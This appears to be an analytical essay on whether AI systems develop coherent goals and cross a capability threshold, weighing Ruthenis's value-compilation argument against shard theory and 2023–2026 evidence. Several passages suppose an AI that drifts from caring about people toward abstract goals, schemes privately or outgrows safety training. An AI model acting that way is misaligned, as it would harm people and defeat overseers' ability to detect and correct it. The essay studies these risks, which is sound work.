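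heuristic: part of the world-model → actions

search: (world-model, target values) → actions

Search receives a description of how things are and how they should be, and works out what to do.

Ruthenis thinks training is unlikely to give the search the goal of earning reward, because the agent may have no concept of what the reward measures, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. The agent's heuristics also contain practical knowledge that the search can't access, and bypassing them would make the agent perform worse at first. So the search begins as a tool for the heuristics, and it becomes more useful as it infers what they are doing.

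In a comment, Ruthenis describes someone camping in a forest who tenses up on hearing a crunch in the dark. The person reflects and concludes that this reaction helps prevent ambushes. Avoiding ambushes can now be a goal in its own right, and it suggests precautions that the original reaction never included, such as watching for movement in the grass. Ruthenis calls this a contextual goal and represents it as a pair consisting of something in the world-model and the value it should have. Here the pair might be (chance of an ambush, as low as possible).

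The agent then treats its contextual goals as clues to more general ones, a process Ruthenis calls *value compilation*. The simplest case is *conjunction*, in which the agent notices that two of its goals together keep a third variable near a certain value, makes that its goal, and stops caring about the original two. For example, a vain man who grew up rich and learned to love expensive cars and silk pillows decides, on reflection, that he really values high status. He can now swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne without regret, though the exchange would have made no sense to him as a child.

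Not all goals merge. Someone's taste in fruit may have nothing to do with their views on the Oxford comma, so they keep both. When goals conflict, the agent weighs them by how strongly each influences its decisions, or breaks one down into the desires behind it. For example, a smoker who wants to be healthy might realise that they smoke to relax and feel cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead.

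The same reactions can also lead to different values depending on the order of events. A person might like looking at spiders and reading about them, but panic when one is near. In a country with few spiders, the person almost never panics and concludes, "I like spiders." After moving somewhere full of them, the person may revise this to liking spiders from a distance, or may suppress the fear because it conflicts with an established value. Someone with the same reactions who had lived among spiders from the start might have decided only that spiders were neat but unnerving.

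For Ruthenis, the vain man shows what could go wrong with an AI. It might begin by caring about people, decide that it only ever liked them as an example of something more abstract, and trade them for a better example, like a car for a yacht. Ruthenis still thought shard theory "basically correct" about how values begin, but disagreed about where they end up. The post's preferred plan, which nobody knows how to carry out, is to stop training when general-purpose search appears, erase the early values and connect the search directly to human values or to a willingness to accept correction.

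### Why the process might end in coherent goals

Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect compilation. One is that an agent with conflicting goals defeats itself. If it pays $10 to join a gym each morning and $10 to cancel each evening, it loses $20 a day and never exercises. Another is that a simpler goal saves the time spent consulting a long list of context-bound goals and settling every conflict. Training might also reward merging directly, because the goals are a good guide to what earns reward only in combination.

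The remaining reason is generalisation. Someone who has learned only the customs of a small community will be lost in an alien civilisation, while someone who wants to satisfy everybody's preferences can still make moral judgments there. In reply to criticism from Turner, Ruthenis added that an agent aimed directly at reward could always create whatever shards it needed in its environment, so it would do at least as well as an agent with any fixed set of shards.

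These are good reasons for an agent to remove some conflicts, but they don't show that it will discard the original goals. The gym member can stop losing money by choosing one policy and sticking to it. The vain man's childhood tastes fit "I value comfort" or "I value beautiful things" as well as they fit "I value status". He could also go on loving silk pillows. If an agent can see that its evidence supports several summaries, it has a reason not to commit fully to one.

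### What coherence theorems imply

Behind the argument about self-defeat stand *coherence theorems*. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns choices between gambles. If an agent's preferences are complete, contain no cycles and meet two further conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + ... + pₙuₙ

Here each u is a number for how good an outcome is, and each p is its probability.

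Turner, commenting on *Value Formation*, denied that such theorems imply a single overall goal. He sees utility as a measure that an agent uses in some contexts to trade off goods such as ice cream and diamonds. A fixed exchange rate between them would stop the agent from wasting either, without making it want to fill the universe with both. Ruthenis accepted that an agent might want only a limited amount, such as a thousand ice creams. But he argued that it could then try to maximise its chance of getting them or how long it has them, and that a sufficiently powerful agent might do drastic things for a tiny gain in certainty.

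Turner is right about the coherence theorems, which constrain an agent's choices but not the mechanism that produces those choices. They also leave open what counts as an outcome, so an agent can coherently want coffee in the morning and not at night. Ruthenis's worry about certainty still holds, but only for an agent that pursues its goals as far as it can, and no coherence theorem implies that an agent will do this.

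Another defender of shard theory questioned Ruthenis about how explicit goals would work, in an exchange under one of Turner's posts. Ruthenis gave the example of a person who hates spiders and accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. Since the person never pictures the house in detail, spiders don't come to mind and the shard against spiders stays inactive. If "no spiders" were an explicit goal, the person would check for them before accepting. The defender asked what would make the person drop the plan after finding spiders, and argued that it would have to be the shard, because noticing spiders changes nothing unless something in the mind objects to them.

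This defender argued that there was no separate planner. Planning happens when the shards' outputs become their next inputs, as when each word a language model produces becomes part of its input for the next. The defender also doubted that agents would want to compile their values. A person who values time with family won't spend years working out a formula for it first, and few children who want to be kind grow up to abandon kindness for a theory.

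Ruthenis answered that most people don't take their philosophical conclusions seriously but that a superintelligence would. Ruthenis was less sure how the system that acts on a mind's summary of its own shards would arise. The two agreed that much of their dispute depended on whether the planner is a separate component. The threshold argument relies on that same unobserved component, so value compilation doesn't independently support the argument.

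### Evidence from people and evolution

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, another short post, defines strong coherence as choosing actions to maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function. Its author sees no sign of this in people or other animals. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals value them for their own sake and didn't merge them into a desire for offspring. The author suspects strong coherence may be unnatural for intelligent systems, but calls the whole post "low confidence speculation".

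Ruthenis reads human behaviour differently, arguing that people don't want to swing wildly between careers or partners, and that they try to find out what they want and act on it consistently. A critic replied in 2023 that people are bad at this, and that the wish for consistency may come from culture. Both observations fit Ruthenis's model, in which compilation is unfinished in humans. That flexibility is also a weakness, because the available evidence can't strongly support a model that allows any degree of incoherence short of superintelligence.

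Richard Ngo takes a middle position in *Value systematization* (2023). He agrees that minds can reorganise their values around simpler principles, but notes that people do this much more with their moral values than with their tastes in food. He thinks AI systems may do it much less than people do.

Pope also disputes the evolutionary argument for the sharp left turn. Its proponents often point out that evolution selected people for having offspring, yet produced a species that invented both spacecraft and contraception. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that humans' sudden gain in capability had a special cause. Evolution adjusts genes very slowly, while brains learn quickly within a lifetime. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once culture preserved what people learned, their capabilities could suddenly grow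 much faster than their genes changed. AI training adjusts the network itself and keeps the results, so there is no comparable loss of learning that, once ended, would cause a similar jump.

This removes much of the support that evolution seemed to give Ruthenis's argument, but the argument doesn't need the analogy, since it rests on what a universal planner could do. The analogy could also still apply, because developers would recreate the circumstances Pope describes if they built an AI system that learned much faster while working than it did in training and could keep and share what it learned.

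### Measuring coherence

Some evidence for contextual goals comes from a small network trained to move a mouse through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues, including Turner, put the cheese elsewhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found eleven parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the mouse by changing them. According to shard theory, values begin as contextual goals like these. But the network can't reflect on its goals, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to such goals in a mind that can.

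Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found growing coherence in language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and asked models which of two they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which every outcome X has an average utility μ and some spread σ:

P(X preferred to Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

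Φ turns the utility gap between two outcomes into a probability, so a gap of zero gives 50%. The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, those models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* had asked for this kind of trend. But a consistent ranking can come from many separate values with stable exchange rates, which is Turner's standard. The models were also answering questions with no consequences for themselves, and a preference on a questionnaire may have little influence on a long task.

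*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, looks at what models do when they fail. The researchers gave models the same task many times and split the error into bias, which is the same from run to run, and variance, which isn't:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1. On the tasks tested, which included science questions and programming, leading models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were often more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less.

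Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure can't distinguish unstable goals from unreliable skill. For example, a chess beginner who always wants to win will still lose in different ways.

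## What AI progress since 2023 shows

### Whether language models count as evidence

Critics of the least forgiving view often point out that language models show no sign of secret plotting. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023), Ruthenis agreed, but noted that people can scheme in private, weigh the effects of different plans and reason their way out of the values they grew up with. If language models can't do these things, he argued, they aren't generally intelligent, and their good behaviour is evidence only about language models. Similarly, nobody would study the computer-controlled opponents in a shooting game from 2000 to learn how a language model works, although people call both "AI".

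Ruthenis added that the same limitation makes the models safe and stops them from doing anything very important. Developers could make them a thousand times larger without risking extinction, but the models still wouldn't found new sciences. Ruthenis worried that a researcher might correctly conclude that language models are safe, then later change the design to fix a weakness without noticing that the safety depended on it.

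One commenter objected that an AI no smarter than a person could still transform research if it were cheap and ran a hundred times faster. Such an AI might also have to write out its reasoning in order to plan, which would let people check it for plots. The commenter put the chance that AI would automate research while still limited in this way at about 15%, and another commenter thought the chance was much higher. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been accurate, but maintained that an AGI need not have the same limits as current models.

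A developer of shard theory asked why future AI should resemble people in the relevant ways. Most people care about others and haven't destroyed the world, so the comparison could just as well be reassuring. Ruthenis answered that the two sides had about equally good evidence, and that those who wanted to build such systems should have to show that the systems were safe.

Another commenter imagined that people feared an alien invasion, and that scientists caught an animal from the aliens' planet. It was as clever as a chimpanzee, summarised novels on request and had no hidden agenda. Surely this would be somewhat reassuring. Ruthenis compared it to a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby city and concludes that the city's rulers mean no harm. The commenter replied that language models do far more impressive things than puppies, and put a number on the evidence. What people had seen of the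 models was 1.5 to 2 times as likely if AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goals as it was if AI couldn't. Bayes' rule gives the effect on someone's beliefs:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who started at 50% would move to between 60% and 67%, a modest change but more than "nearly no data" would produce. To make the likelihood ratio close to 1, Ruthenis has to assume that language models are very different from AGI. That difference is part of what the threshold argument is supposed to establish, so a defender of the threshold can't assume it in order to dismiss the evidence.

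### What Ruthenis predicted

In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis gave a less than 2% chance that GPT-4 already had fluid intelligence, and so was a weak AGI, but still expected AGI in less than ten years. A commenter asked why success would be near if nobody had made progress on fluid intelligence. Ruthenis replied by comparing AGI to a technology with ten necessary components, nine of which engineers already know how to build.

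By March 2025 Ruthenis had become more doubtful about language models. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis predicted that they would become useful tools but would not innovate on their own, and that reports of AI making discoveries would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, to help mainly where a computer can easily check the answer. Ruthenis also predicted that AGI would need a different approach, perhaps 5 to 15 years away, and that by default everyone would die within a year of its discovery. Ruthenis made one exception for the possibility that AI would solve mathematics, because the consequences would be hard to estimate and "might invalidate the rest of my predictions".

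Ruthenis returned to the subject that September in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). After trying the latest models on mathematics and programming, Ruthenis was more confident than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI. But Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance that they would become transformative, or even cause human extinction, without being AGI.

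To explain how both could be true, Ruthenis described an enormous flowchart that lists the right response to every possible series of observations. It would behave just like a general intelligence without working like one, and a smaller chart would be a worse imitation. A language model might be a good enough imitation to be deadly, though Ruthenis doubted that anyone would have the computing power to build one that good.

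The flowchart preserves the claim about how general intelligence works, but it undermines Ruthenis's 2023 view that a system below the threshold was too limited to transform the world or threaten it. If an imitation can do both, people have good reason to study how imitations behave and how to control them. Ruthenis accepted that policy should be largely the same in either case.

### New mathematics

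In 2023, Ruthenis cited the absence of scientific breakthroughs as one piece of evidence that language models lacked fluid intelligence. Several have since come in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians' shock at what AI could do had turned to something like wonder by the start of 2026. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026).

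OpenAI followed in August with ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It said each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Many such failures would mean the model is less efficient at mathematics, but the ten results would still be new.

*The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, beating the standard methods' guarantee even slightly is as hard as solving a large class of problems thought to have no fast solution. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method always gets at least about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the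 proof means that any fast method guaranteeing more would also give fast solutions to that whole class. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

The next reported result was in linear programming, the problem of choosing the best quantities under constraints such as limited money or staff. Mathematicians had long wanted an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who studies such methods, reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had found one in November.

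These results refute the prediction that reported AI discoveries would turn out to have little substance. They also count against the idea that models only produce variations on what people have already written. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis cited a supposed AI discovery for which scientists had picked a problem they already knew to be easy, and considered that choice about 90% of the work. People also chose the problems behind these results, but experts had failed to solve them for years.

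Ruthenis's exception for mathematics does not strictly apply yet, since much of mathematics remains unsolved. But Ruthenis had doubted that faster work on conjectures would bring major changes even in exact fields, and a new construction for a central conjecture could bring such changes. A defender of the threshold can still point out that people posed these questions and recognised their importance. It is a different achievement to invent, without being asked, a concept that mathematicians adopt and build on.

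In 2023, Ruthenis proposed a test for something close to this. Researchers would choose an obscure branch of mathematics with few practical uses, so that a model couldn't learn its results indirectly from other subjects. They would train the model only on what people knew up to some date, then guide it through the discoveries made since. Each step would be small, but all of them together would be too much for a single leap. To reach the end, the model would have to form new concepts, remember them and use them to form more.

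An open problem serves the same purpose as a training cut-off date, because nobody knows the answer yet. It also avoids a weakness in Ruthenis's design, where a guide who knows the later discoveries could give them away through hints. But one proof doesn't show that a model can keep building on its own concepts for as long as a research field does. The 2026 proofs are strong evidence of novelty, but weaker evidence of the self-sustaining process that Ruthenis expects past the threshold.

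### New puzzles and uneven skills

ARC-AGI-3 tests fluid intelligence more directly. It consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in March 2026 with *ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

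The claim of "zero fluid intelligence" is hard to maintain after this. On the module account of language models, training could have added modules for this kind of puzzle. An earlier ARC test gave a hint of something similar, when a Gemini model named the colours of the squares in its reasoning although its input contained only numbers. But familiarity with the format doesn't give a model the rules of a new environment. The gap between the two setups also matters, because Ruthenis's definition requires a system to adapt without outside help, and here people's changes to the surrounding software added 30 points.

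In 2023, a commenter predicted that a good test would find modest fluid intelligence in the models of the time and then fairly continuous improvement. The results from March and November can't confirm that the improvement was continuous. The rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months could be a sudden jump, or steady growth that only became visible once models were good enough to finish an environment.

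Outside mathematics and puzzles, AI's record is much more mixed. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster scored ten predictions made in January about what AI would manage that year. Five of the tasks had seemed about 80% likely, and five harder ones about 20%. By August, several AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had done roughly what the hardest mathematical prediction required. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than the forecaster had expected.

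Results in games were similar. When readers of *A Bear Case* asked what would change Ruthenis's mind, one critic summarized the answer as AI beating *Pokémon* on the first try, solving programming and making people unnecessary for decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June a newer Claude model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, AI agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty, but none of the 21 runs played two levels higher.

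The same unevenness appears inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents finished 23% unaided in March and 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

A forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* helps show what this unevenness is like. It uses the *time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. For programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but more like hours or days at 90%.

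Suppose instead that a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task of length t would be

P(success) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of fatal mistakes. The 50% horizon would then be only about 6.6 times the 90% horizon, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6. A gap between days and years is far larger. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, while the model can do others almost regardless of length. Ruthenis described something similar in *A Bear Case*, where models are good at scattered points in the space of problems and at whatever lies close by. But Ruthenis took the points to be problems whose solutions were in the training data, which can't explain proofs that nobody had written.

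### How others changed their minds

Ruthenis had borrowed the picture of scattered points from Cole Wyeth, another sceptic about language models. Wyeth lost a bet against rapid progress when Opus 4.6 scored even higher than Wyeth had expected, and came to think that very short timelines were more likely than not. Wyeth had already admitted underestimating how much models could improve by reasoning in writing. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts had grown sceptical of short timelines in 2025, but in early 2026 many suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. *A Bear Case* had predicted nearly the reverse, that by the end of 2025 the evidence would leave little room for more optimistic views of language models.

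Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepts much of Ruthenis's description but treats fluid intelligence as a matter of degree, with no threshold. He thinks current models rely heavily on crystallized intelligence and have less fluid intelligence than people tend to assume, especially over long periods. But he expects AI to be able to do all AI research and development within about five and a half years, before it fully matches people at learning new things. If he is right, weak fluid intelligence won't keep AI from transforming research, and Ruthenis's claim that systems below the threshold are useless for research will be wrong.

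### Three readings of the record

Perhaps there is no threshold, and models are strong where developers have plenty of data and can easily check answers, and weak elsewhere. Gradual improvement can still look like a jump on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time, and raising its accuracy per step to 99% raises that to about 61%. If there is no threshold, the weak areas should improve gradually as developers train on more kinds of work, and each new kind should take less training than the last.

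AI may instead have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing. Ruthenis said that a weak AGI would be hard to recognise, and the new proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 results are what an early planner might produce. If so, models should soon cope with work that developers never trained them for, including work that nobody can easily check. Safety methods that shape only learned habits should start to fail as the planner takes over more decisions. But this reading is awkward for Ruthenis, because people would already have spent some time with an AGI and survived. His claim that agency overhang would carry the first AGI to superintelligence within a few steps of training would be wrong.

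If the threshold still lies ahead, the unevenness should persist despite more training, and AI should keep doing best where answers are easy to check. In a September 2025 reply to Ruthenis, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggested that the missing piece was the ability to keep learning after training. He thought that models without this ability clearly weren't AGI, but that adding it might not require larger models. Finding the missing piece would be more dangerous now than in 2023, because the resulting planner could draw on far better skills from the start.

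The record fits the first reading best. Models have unevenly gained abilities that were supposed to require crossing the threshold, and no single design change accounts for this. Someone who thinks the threshold lies ahead can still explain this record by moving more abilities below it, as Ruthenis did with the flowchart. A better test would measure how much new training a model needs before it can do a new kind of work. That amount should fall steadily if there is no threshold, already be small if AI has crossed one, and stay large until some new discovery if the threshold lies ahead.

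### Why the danger has been low so far

In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

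This supports part of what Ruthenis argued in December 2023. If models are safe mostly because they can't do enough harm, the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that anyone knows how to align them or that more capable models will be safe. But the same conclusion follows if abilities grow smoothly, so the review is not evidence for a threshold.

Developers can learn by trial and error only if they can survive and notice failures, and if those failures resemble the ones later systems will have. Today's failures are survivable because current systems have limited abilities. The dispute over the threshold is about whether later failures will resemble today's. METR doubts whether developers would notice failures, and slower or smoother progress wouldn't remove that doubt unless developers used the time to get better at detecting misalignment.
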